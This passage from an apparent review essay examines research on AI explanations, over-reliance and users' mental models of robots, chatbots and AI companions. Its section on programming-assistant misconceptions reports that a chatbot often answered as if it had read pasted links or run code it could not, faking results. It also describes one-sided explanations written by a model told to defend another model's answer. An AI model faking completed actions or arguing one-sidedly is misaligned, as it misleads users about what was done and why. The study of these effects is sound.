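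Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a basic $3. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

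- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace, which resembles what the largest AI companies show their users
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a different model argued that the answer was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

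Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

This is not the over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The table gives both.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
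| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper also reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted), which can be used to check the over-reliance rates. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of wrong answers accepted is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. For the answer alone, this is 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 55% for traces, 52% for summaries, 58% for one-sided explanations and 47% for two-sided ones. These differ slightly from the figures above because the paper's tables are slightly inconsistent.

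Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for traces are evidence against this. People who saw a trace accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often than people who saw the answer alone, and accepted wrong answers almost equally often. They were better at telling the two apart, as they should be if an explanation is informative. The figures for one-sided explanations fit the conclusion a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 4 points, but acceptance of right answers rose by about 14.

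The answer-only group also had the highest false-trust ratio of the five groups. Palod and colleagues suggest in a footnote that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That is plausible, but participants in the other groups knew just as little, so the explanations presumably helped them do better. Palod and colleagues state that only two-sided explanations reduced false trust below the answer-only level, but in their results all four kinds did.

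The false-trust ratio is an awkward measure of harm. People given one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than the answer-only group, but their ratio was lower because their acceptance of right answers rose even more. The ratio also depends on how often the AI is right. If R1 had been right nine times out of ten and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the ratio would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with traces.

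With 25 people per group, each figure in the table comes from only about 100 judgements. Compared with the answer alone, one-sided explanations could have changed acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18, based on a rough 95% interval that treats the judgements as independent. The study therefore can't show that one-sided explanations increased over-reliance or rule out a substantial increase. The effect of traces on acceptance of right answers is somewhat clearer, at roughly 2 to 28 points. Both intervals should probably be wider, because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other.

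Palod and colleagues' own regressions use two-sided explanations as the baseline, rather than the answer alone. Against that baseline, people who saw a one-sided explanation had about 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = .017), and people who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging correctly (p = .032). But these are two of fifteen such tests, and a simpler comparison of the same groups gives intervals consistent with no difference. The best-supported result is that people accept more errors when an explanation argues only for an answer than when it argues for and against it. This gives little evidence about what happens when there is no explanation.

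Two-sided explanations look promising. People who saw them accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as people who saw the answer alone, but more of the answers they accepted were right, so the explanations did more than make people suspicious. Reasoning traces did equally well on overall accuracy. They led people to accept more right answers, while two-sided explanations worked partly by helping people reject wrong ones. Which is better depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

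The results also varied with whether participants thought they could solve a problem, which they reported before seeing R1's answer. Those who said they knew how to solve it were most accurate when they saw the answer alone (80%). Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with two-sided explanations (64%, against 47% with the answer alone). Those who said they could not solve it did best with traces (59%, against 57% with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone). These subgroups are small, but the argument for over-trust is mainly about people in the last one, and explanations seem to have helped them.

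The strongest sign of over-trust in the study comes from a separate question, asked after each judgement, about whether the explanation had helped participants understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones and 57% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from a different model, which had been given R1's answer and told to defend it. Participants were therefore most likely to feel they understood R1's reasoning when reading text R1 had not written, much as the illusion of explanatory depth would predict.

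When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The direction of causation is somewhat uncertain because participants rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, and accepting it may have made them more inclined to call the trace helpful.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

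Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different account of why explanations so often fail to help. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of catching its mistakes. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer. They argue that earlier studies mostly used tasks like this, including Bansal and colleagues' law questions, where following the AI's argument is nearly as hard as answering the question. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes errors easy to spot.

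They tested this on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so a person could catch the error by tracing the path instead of solving the whole maze.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In large ones (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, made people more accurate. The second experiment replaced the path with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but took much more effort to check, and people over-relied more than with the path.

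However, people given written directions did not over-rely on the AI more than people who saw only its recommendation. This counts against the idea that any explanation signals competence. If it did, the written directions should have made people trust the AI more, even if few followed them. The result is similar to that of the photocopier study, in which an empty reason no longer made people more likely to agree once the request was large enough to think about.

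In a third, exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on the AI's help when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to use, as the account predicts.

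However, the researchers built these explanations to expose every error, because a wrong path always crossed a wall that anyone could recognise. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer may contain no visible flaw, or only one that an expert would notice. The researchers also tried to keep trust out of the experiments, partly by always calling the recommendations "suggestions", which a company selling a chatbot has less reason to do. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) similarly argues that the cost-benefit account can explain some of the mixed findings but may not apply to explainable AI in general.

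The cost-benefit account fits several of the results with language models. Readers could find the error in Theta's explanation about Brazil by dividing one population by the other, and people caught more errors of that kind. Palod and colleagues' participants could rarely check the physics, so under this account explanations should not have helped them much. Their improvement with reasoning traces is therefore harder to explain. Perhaps some of them noticed hesitation or confusion in the traces for wrong answers, though the study did not test this.

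Explanations appear to make little difference to how well people perform with AI advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but in studies with 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people given AI advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation, such as highlighting important features or showing similar examples, did not significantly change the result.

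Haag's analysis measures how often people made the right decision overall, so it does not settle whether explanations cause over-trust. A small average gain could mean that explanations changed very little, or that people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones and the two effects nearly cancelled out, as they did on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews. In the second case, the same explanations would do more harm in a job where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

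## The view that a useful account need not match the internal state

A third position in the argument about explanations holds that users mainly need to predict what an agent will do, above all when it will fail, and that a false account of its workings can serve if the predictions are right. People on the other two sides tend to assume that a false account is a bad thing to have. Navigators who steer by the stars still calculate as though the sky were a sphere turning around the Earth. Wortham and colleagues accepted something similar when they allowed that a person's theory of a robot's mind could be inaccurate as long as it predicted behaviour.

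### Prediction without the mechanism

Dennett defended the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, largely by arguing that it works. The user assumes that the agent is rational. She works out what it ought to believe from where it is and what it can sense, and what it ought to want from what it is for. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. If a fallen shelf blocks the delivery robot's usual corridor, she can predict in a second or two that it will see the shelf and go round by the kitchen. An engineer could make the same prediction from the robot's map and planning software, but it would take far longer, and the user has access to neither.

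Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, apply this view to explanations. Their example is Mary, who stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A list of the states of billions of neurons would be closer to the mechanism, but nobody could use it. They take no side on whether beliefs and desires are real, and treat them as useful summaries of something far more complicated. They also quote Dennett's remark that small children can operate a video recorder without knowing how it works, because they know what each sequence of buttons does.

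However, knowing the buttons won't help the child predict what the recorder does with a jammed tape. Dennett recognised that these shortcuts assume a device is working as it should, and that we may have to look at the mechanism when it breaks down. This is awkward for the third position, because its supporters most want users to predict failures.

### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords opposed deploying AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that this holds machines to a standard that judges and loan officers don't meet. People explain a decision by giving reasons that justify it, not by describing the brain process that produced it. A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing someone, but not how her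 brain arrived at those weights. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides, though they would accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

People also often misreport the causes of their own behaviour, according to evidence reviewed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, and those who felt they had chosen to do so tended to move towards the essay's view. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people reported their new opinion. In the best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it had mattered.

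Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their behaviour from a theory of what usually causes such behaviour. People's reports of these causes are therefore right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking example tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they are aware of the process of deciding. This objection does little to weaken the comparison with machines, because users usually want to know what caused a machine's decision.

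The double-standard argument only partly supports the third position. Zerilli and colleagues mainly consider people affected by a decision, who need to contest it or know what to change. In one explanation they recommend, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if 10% or less of her driving had taken place at night. This explanation leaves out the mechanism, but it must accurately describe how the system responds to her data. Their argument therefore supports accounts that omit the internal state more than accounts that misdescribe it.

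Other philosophers defend the double standard of demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for it. One possible reason is that people can often predict each other's mistakes by imagining what they would do themselves, even when the other person's stated reasons are false. A neural network, however, may fail on a case that no person would find difficult. People probably overestimate how well they can predict each other, though. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think we demand more transparency from algorithms because we wrongly believe we understand how humans decide.

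### Learning when an AI fails

Researchers distinguish functional mental models, which cover what a system does and how to use it, from structural ones, which also cover how it works. Knowing that a navigation app is unreliable in tunnels is functional knowledge, and knowing why, which is that tunnels block satellite signals, is structural.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that functional knowledge can be enough. It examines how people learn an AI's "error boundary", which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. The boundary is a function, f, that is true when the AI's recommendation is right and false when it is wrong. The user's mental model, m, is a guess at f based on whatever features of the case the user can see. Users over-rely on the AI when m is true and f is false.

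Participants played an online game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players who accepted Marvin's judgement won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button that computed the correct answer, which earned nothing. Accepting was therefore profitable on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers made the rule for defects random, so players couldn't learn to inspect the objects themselves and could profit only by learning when Marvin failed.

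On average, players came closer to the best possible choices over time. Marvin failed on every small circle, but one player, after an early loss, overrode it only on small red ones. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override Marvin on those, and made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds she had worked out that colour didn't matter, and she made almost no further mistakes. She didn't need to know why Marvin failed on small circles.

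Players did worse when Marvin failed on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's recommendation outside the pattern earned only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a player who always pressed the button lost very little. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, and may have removed some who had tried but failed to learn.

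Two AIs with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ in how useful they are, because one fails in a pattern that people can learn. But players in the game learned the pattern only because they found out after each round whether they had been right. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, describe an AI agent that answers questions on behalf of an absent colleague, where there is no such feedback. Someone who doubts an answer has no independent way to find out what the colleague thinks, and so can't learn when the agent gets it wrong. Developers can sometimes supply the missing knowledge, and *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users directly how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

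### Does knowing how it works improve oversight?

Research on safety-critical machines suggests that it helps to understand how a machine works. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate the controls.

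Rismani and colleagues expected the same of an AI writing assistant, but found something closer to the opposite. They asked 48 people with little experience of such tools to write a job application letter in 15 to 20 minutes. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the software filters them. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

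A short test confirmed that the people who had learned how the assistant worked understood it better. But their letters contained more errors per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to letter length. They also rated the assistant as easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the researchers' ratings of their letters for relevance, flow and tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer explanation may have worked as a sign of competence and encouraged over-trust.

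This is weak evidence that structural knowledge harms oversight. An earlier pilot with eight people found the opposite, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions the functional group accepted and 11% of those the structural group accepted. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 10 of 24 in the structural group, which matters because the outcome was grammar. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but with only 48 people they could easily have missed one.

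The structural video also seems to have left out the most important part of the system, a second request to the language model that inserted the mistakes. The video's listed topics don't include this step. Someone who learned only that a language model writes likely continuations would have little reason to expect bad grammar. Participants all noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so they needed to proofread more than they needed to predict.

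### Thinking about what the AI knows

People may do better with an AI if they think about what it knows, even if they don't know how it works. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People got 55.5% right alone. Help from GPT-4o raised this by about 24 percentage points. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by about 16, although it got only 39% right by itself.

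To measure theory of mind, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's messages for signs that the writer was considering what information the AI had or what it could do. A user who writes "you can't see the diagram, so I'll describe it" would presumably score higher than one who only pastes in the question. People with higher scores did better when working with the AI, but not reliably better when working alone. The AI also gave better responses on questions where a user showed more of this behaviour than usual. A fixed trait, such as experience with chatbots, would not explain that variation.

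The contrast between working alone and with AI is less sharp than it sounds. On the main measure, the estimated link between theory of mind and success alone was also positive. The 95% interval for the additional link when people had AI help ran from 0.02 to 1.26, barely excluding zero. A narrower measure gave a clearer contrast. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't establish causation, since a well-written message may get a better answer whether or not its author thought about what the AI knew.

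These results fit the third position without proving it. The scores measure whether people considered what the AI knew, not whether they were right about it, and people could do this without an account of the network's activations. Exchanging messages may also have helped people correct their picture of the AI. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the 2020 experiment with reviews and law questions, in which people received AI advice but could not reply. They found that people with the advice did worse than people working alone on every item the AI got wrong. In the conversations, people improved even on questions the model could not solve alone.

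### Where two accounts come apart

The main reply to the third position is that an account can predict well for a long time and then fail without warning. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the office doorway 60 times in eight sunny working weeks. It stops on all 40 bright mornings, when the corridor is busy, and on none of the 20 dark evenings, when the corridor is empty. The woman who thinks it wants to let people through would have predicted all 60 cases correctly, and so would a technician who knows that the sensor mistakes sunlight on the metal strip for a drop. The figures are invented, but they show that a perfect record may not reveal which account is correct.

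| Situation | Woman's prediction | Technician's prediction | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright morning, busy | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Dark evening, empty | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Overcast morning, busy | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Bright Sunday, empty | Drives on | Stops | Stops |

On the first overcast morning, the woman may step into the robot's path. A defender of the third position could answer that she doesn't need to know about the sensor, because after a few grey mornings she could learn that the robot stops at this door when the sun is out. That is true, but her rule covers only this door. If the company moves the robot to a building with a polished steel threshold by the lift, the technician will expect trouble there too, while the woman will have to learn this from experience.

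Software updates create the same problem. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which a more accurate version of an AI could make the team of user and AI perform worse, because the new version failed on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. Knowing how the old version worked might not help users unless someone told them what had changed.

Feedback can't correct a false account if the user doesn't notice the failure. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a programmer who uses an AI coding agent and a ".gitignore" file, which lists the files that version-control software should leave out. If she wrongly believes that the agent can't read those files, she may send passwords to an outside company without noticing. One sentence of functional knowledge ("the agent can read these files") would protect her,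 but someone has to foresee the failure to write it. Structural knowledge is most likely to be useful when nobody has foreseen the failure.

### What would decide between the positions

The disagreement is therefore about whether an accurate account of how a system works helps people predict unfamiliar failures. To test this, researchers could teach one group how the robot's sensor works, a second group a false story that fits its usual behaviour equally well, and a third group only a list of known failures. All three groups would train for the same length of time, until they predicted familiar cases equally well. Participants would then predict how the robot would behave in conditions none of them had seen, including some in which it fails and some in which it does not.

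If the first group predicted more of the new failures without raising more false alarms, false accounts would have a drawback that does not show up in ordinary use. If all three groups did equally well, the third position would be much stronger, at least for that kind of machine. The cruise-control evidence comes closest to such a test, but it compares drivers who understood the system with drivers who knew only its controls, not with drivers whose false account worked.

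The answer may also depend on the machine. A sentence or two can accurately explain why the delivery robot stops. Nobody can yet explain how a large language model works both accurately and briefly enough for an ordinary user. The first group in that experiment would therefore have to learn a simplification, which might mislead them about unfamiliar cases.

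## What people believe about machines that do not explain themselves

People have misread a trash barrel's wobble and a robot stopped at a puddle, so false accounts do occur, but we can't tell from these cases how common they are or whether an explanation would have corrected them. To find out, researchers have to explain a machine to some people and not to others, then check both groups' accounts against how it is known to work. Wortham and colleagues, who gave the early warning about self-deception, are among the few who have done this.

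### A robot with six drives

For *Improving robot transparency*, Wortham and colleagues used R5, a small tracked robot made from low-cost parts. It moved around a pen looking for humans, as a rescue robot might after a building collapse. Its software contained six "drives", or possible goals, and a drive could interrupt any other with a lower priority. From highest to lowest, they were:

- **Sleep:** shut down for a fixed time to save the battery, but only near an obstacle, where nobody would trip over the robot.
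- **Protect motors:** stop and signal for help if the motors draw too much current.
- **Moving so look:** scan for obstacles whenever the robot is moving.
- **Detect human:** on sensing heat that might come from a person, move about and flash coloured lights so that the person moves and the sensor can confirm them.
- **Emergency avoid:** back away from a close obstacle and turn.
- **Roam:** explore the pen.

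A question such as "Why do the lights flash?" therefore had a correct answer, though few people would guess it from watching the robot. The explanation was a live diagram of the robot's drives, with readable labels. Each part lit up as the robot carried it out, and nobody told viewers how to read the diagram.

In the first experiment, the pilot study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot and a researcher, and 23 of them saw the diagram alongside it. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, 27 of them with the diagram on a large monitor. The researchers kept the monitor on for some periods and off for others over three days, so they did not assign each visitor at random.

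Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored every answer 0 (inaccurate or missing), 1 (partly accurate) or 2 (accurate). The question about stopping proved ambiguous in the online experiment, so the researchers dropped it there, leaving a maximum score of 6.

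| | Online, no display | Online, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of account (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised accuracy from just under a third of the available points to more than half. The gain was statistically significant in both the online experiment (p = .0065) and the in-person one (p = .0013). It was also similar in size in both, which makes it more believable because the settings were quite different.

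It is less clear that people without the display formed false accounts, because a blank answer and a wrong one both scored 0. A low score could therefore reflect a false account or no account at all. Of the online viewers who did not see the display, 68% said they understood the robot's objective. They may all have been right despite the group's low score, because the objective was worth at most two of the six points.

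### Errors that the display did not correct

Some of the accounts were certainly false. One participant suggested the robot was "Trying to create a 3d map of the area?" and had at one stage expected it to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was "aiming for the black spot in the picture", and a third that it was "maybe finding certain colours". All three had degrees in science, technology, engineering or maths. Wortham and colleagues think people built a plausible story from what was in the pen and what they already knew about robots. Many also credited the robot with much more complex aims and abilities than it had.

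The researchers give these quotations as evidence that many people who saw the display still misunderstood the robot, not as examples of what people invent when a machine does not explain itself.

People can miss an explanation even when it is on screen, as happened when the robot slept. The display highlighted "Sleep" whenever the robot sat still with its lights off, yet only one online viewer who had the display gave this as the reason it stopped. Others thought the question was about the robot's brief pauses to scan. For the second experiment, the researchers reworded the question to ask about the times when all the lights went out, and six of the 55 visitors answered correctly. About half of the visitors had the display, but they still had to look at it at the right moment and connect the label with what the robot was doing.

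The 59% in *Using other minds*, the highest accuracy in any of Wortham's experiments, matches the in-person score of 3.52 out of 6. But the accuracy may have been only 44%. Wortham and colleagues write that they included the reworded question in the second experiment, which would make the maximum score 8, although their results table still gives a scale of 0 to 6.

Online, almost twice as many people said the robot was "thinking" when they saw the display of its decision process, although they rated it no more intelligent. Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. They suggest that viewers had assumed moving around a room was easy and were surprised by how many steps it took. The difference was smaller in person and not statistically significant.

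A robot working in a collapsed building can't carry a large monitor. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had their robot speak as it selected its behaviours, and found that this improved people's understanding about as much as the display had. But *Using other minds* reports that a talking robot also made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood it, and suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. Someone who is right about half of what the robot does, but now feels sure about all of it, may be less likely to notice their mistakes about the other half.

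When Wortham fitted the robot with a simple bee-like cover, people's accounts of it became more accurate, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover also drew their attention away from the explanation, so it helped less.

### Feeling that a robot makes sense

Most studies of robots that explain themselves collect people's ratings but never check what they believe. *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020) tested a social robot that did surprising or undesirable things and then explained them in everyday psychological terms. Every type of explanation tested led people to rate the behaviour as more understandable and more desirable. Stating what the robot was doing raised the ratings about as much as giving a reason, and combining the two in a causal explanation raised them most.

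These ratings don't measure accuracy, and they are harder to interpret because stating an action raised them about as much as giving a reason did. For example, "I am driving to the window" doesn't explain why the robot is going there. Perhaps the statement clarified what the robot was doing, which can be unclear, or perhaps any remark worked like the empty reason at the photocopier and made the robot seem more sensible.

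Ratings do not always rise, though. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), 92 people watched short videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a harder version of noughts and crosses. In two groups, one robot only announced its moves, while the other also gave reasons for its moves, such as that it had blocked a line. In a control group, both robots only announced their moves. After each of three videos, participants bet on which robot would win.

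Participants rated the robot that explained its moves as more lifelike and somewhat more human-like, but not as significantly more competent, intelligent or safe. They also did not bet on it more. The red robot received 61% of the bets when neither robot explained its moves and 54% when only the red robot did. This null result is partly reassuring because both robots used the same trained neural network to choose their moves, so anyone who thought the explaining robot was the better player would have been wrong. But the videos showed only three moves by each robot, and Ambsdorf and colleagues think a longer game might have produced an effect.

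The researchers didn't ask participants why they thought a robot had made a particular move. If they had, repeating the robot's own explanation might not have been a correct answer, because a separate program generated the explanations after each move was chosen. It applied 12 handwritten rules to the board and the chosen move to find a justification.

The control group, which received no explanations, placed significantly more bets on the red robot, although the two robots were equally skilled. Ambsdorf and colleagues suggest that this preference might have come from the colour, a slight difference in voice, the side of the table or the particular moves.

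### Learning without an assistant

In *Let people fail! Exploring the influence of explainable virtual and robotic agents* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), the agent gave explanations that were true of its decisions. It chose its actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the current situation, and explained an action by stating one of the tests it had used. For instance, it might advise adding water to a steam generator because the water level was at or below 25.

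The participants had 30 minutes to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant, with no instructions about its goals or rules. Forty-four of them could ask an agent what it would do and why. The agent was a computer for 22 of them and a humanoid robot called iCub for the other 22. Another 11 participants had no agent. Everyone then ran the plant for ten minutes and took a test on it.

Matarese and colleagues expected the people with an agent to learn more, but the self-taught group scored higher than three of the four assisted groups. Each agent came in two versions, which chose their explanations differently, and the exception was the group with one version of the robot. The difference was clearest on questions that gave the state of the plant and asked what would cause a particular action, which were close to the "why" questions the agent had been answering.

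The self-taught group had also made more moves, produced more energy and damaged the plant more often during training. They may have learned more because they spent less time on each decision and saw the results of more mistakes. The result is a reason to doubt that explanations always improve understanding, but it bears only indirectly on machines that do not explain themselves. The self-taught group had no agent, rather than an agent that gave advice without reasons, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of having advice. The test also covered the power plant, not the agent's decision tree. With only 11 people in the self-taught group, a few quick learners could have made much of the difference.

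### What users think a chatbot is doing

A chatbot usually shows little of what happens between the user's message and its reply, so people come up with their own explanations. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) describes a study of AI image generation by Lee, Yadav and colleagues. One user in the study thought the system was "analyzing what I typed into it", and another thought it was "trying to search for results". The first explanation is roughly right, but the second describes a search engine better than a program that makes new images.

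In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), people waiting for a program to build a 3D scene blamed the delay on their internet connection, the hardware or the amount of computation. Any of these mechanical explanations could have been correct. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), some participants thought a chatbot paused because it was "thinking", and a few felt some sympathy for its effort. A busy server can cause the same pause without the model doing any extra work, so users can't tell from the wait alone whether they are right.

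How people explain a machine's behaviour may depend on what they already know. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. People with a background in computer science or long experience of chatbots treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices were more likely to think the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny or frightening.

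As far as their reports show, none of these studies checked each user's account against a record of what the system was doing. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because the researchers knew exactly what their chatbot could do. They used logs from a free service that ran OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The service's published code shows that it could not search the web, run programs, open files or remember earlier conversations, so it could not read the page when a user pasted in a link and asked for a summary.

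A language model screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python and flagged 754, which the researchers checked by hand. They found that 450, about 4% of all those screened, contained a request that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. This figure does not measure how many users held false beliefs. Some may have been testing the chatbot. Others may have held a false belief, such as thinking that an answer came from up-to-date documentation, that never led them to make an impossible request.

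O'Brien and colleagues first tried to identify a wider range of misconceptions but could not agree on them. For instance, the annotators couldn't tell whether a user who asks if a program "works" believes that the chatbot will run it. They limited the study to eight clearer types.

The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. It explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and in others it responded as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest where the chatbot could most easily fake the result. This complicates the argument that users form false accounts because a system doesn't explain itself, since a user who pastes in a link and gets a plausible summary has more reason to believe the chatbot can open web pages than one who gets no reply. Many chatbots can now open web pages, so the same request would often be reasonable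 today, but users still have to know which abilities are switched on.

Teaching people how language models work has had mixed results. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people without a technical background look inside a language model. For each layer, the tool displays the words closest to the model's internal state. Users can also copy a state from one prompt to another. A model given "The Colosseum is in the city of" predicts "Rome", but if a user copies in a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model predicts "Paris". This shows that the copied state carries information that affects the answer.

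Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with an existing tool that shows how the parts of a language model fit together. The 61 participants took a knowledge test afterwards, and the comparison was inconclusive. PatchLens users explored more, with 21 of 32 writing their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 people who used the other tool. Since everyone used one of the two tools, the result can't show what people would have believed without an explanation. Lincroft and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that included people who had no lesson. Scores on language models fell in every group, with or without a lesson, although interactive lessons improved understanding of three other topics.

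### Companions that seem to care

Misconceptions about AI companions, chatbots designed for an ongoing relationship with the user, may be harder to spot because much of what the user notices is real. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that users are right that a companion responds and adapts to them but often wrong about how. A user may think her companion has come to know her and been changed by the relationship, as a friend would be. But in a typical system, the neural network stays the same throughout. Other software stores facts about her as text, and the network processes that text again each time it writes a reply.

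A user who gets a good-morning message from her AI companion may think it missed her, when a timer prompted the network to write a greeting. Either account would lead her to expect another message tomorrow morning. The two lead to different expectations if someone edits the stored text or switches off the timer, and a user who believes the companion missed her might then feel that a friend has forgotten her.

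Fabes and colleagues distinguish "constitutive" changes, which alter the network itself, from "configurative" changes, which alter editable files. Researchers can check users' accounts against this distinction. But the argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how many users hold the false account. Someone who says that her AI companion "cares" may believe it literally, or may be speaking as people do about a fictional character such as Donald Duck. Researchers could help separate the two in a survey by asking what she thinks would happen to her companion's affection if the company deleted the stored text.

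### Blaming the wrong agent

When several agents work together, a user may also be wrong about which one caused a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers. Once a minute, one adviser suggested how many aircraft to use in defence, and the other suggested how many to use in attack. The player then chose the numbers, and learned the final score only at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes.

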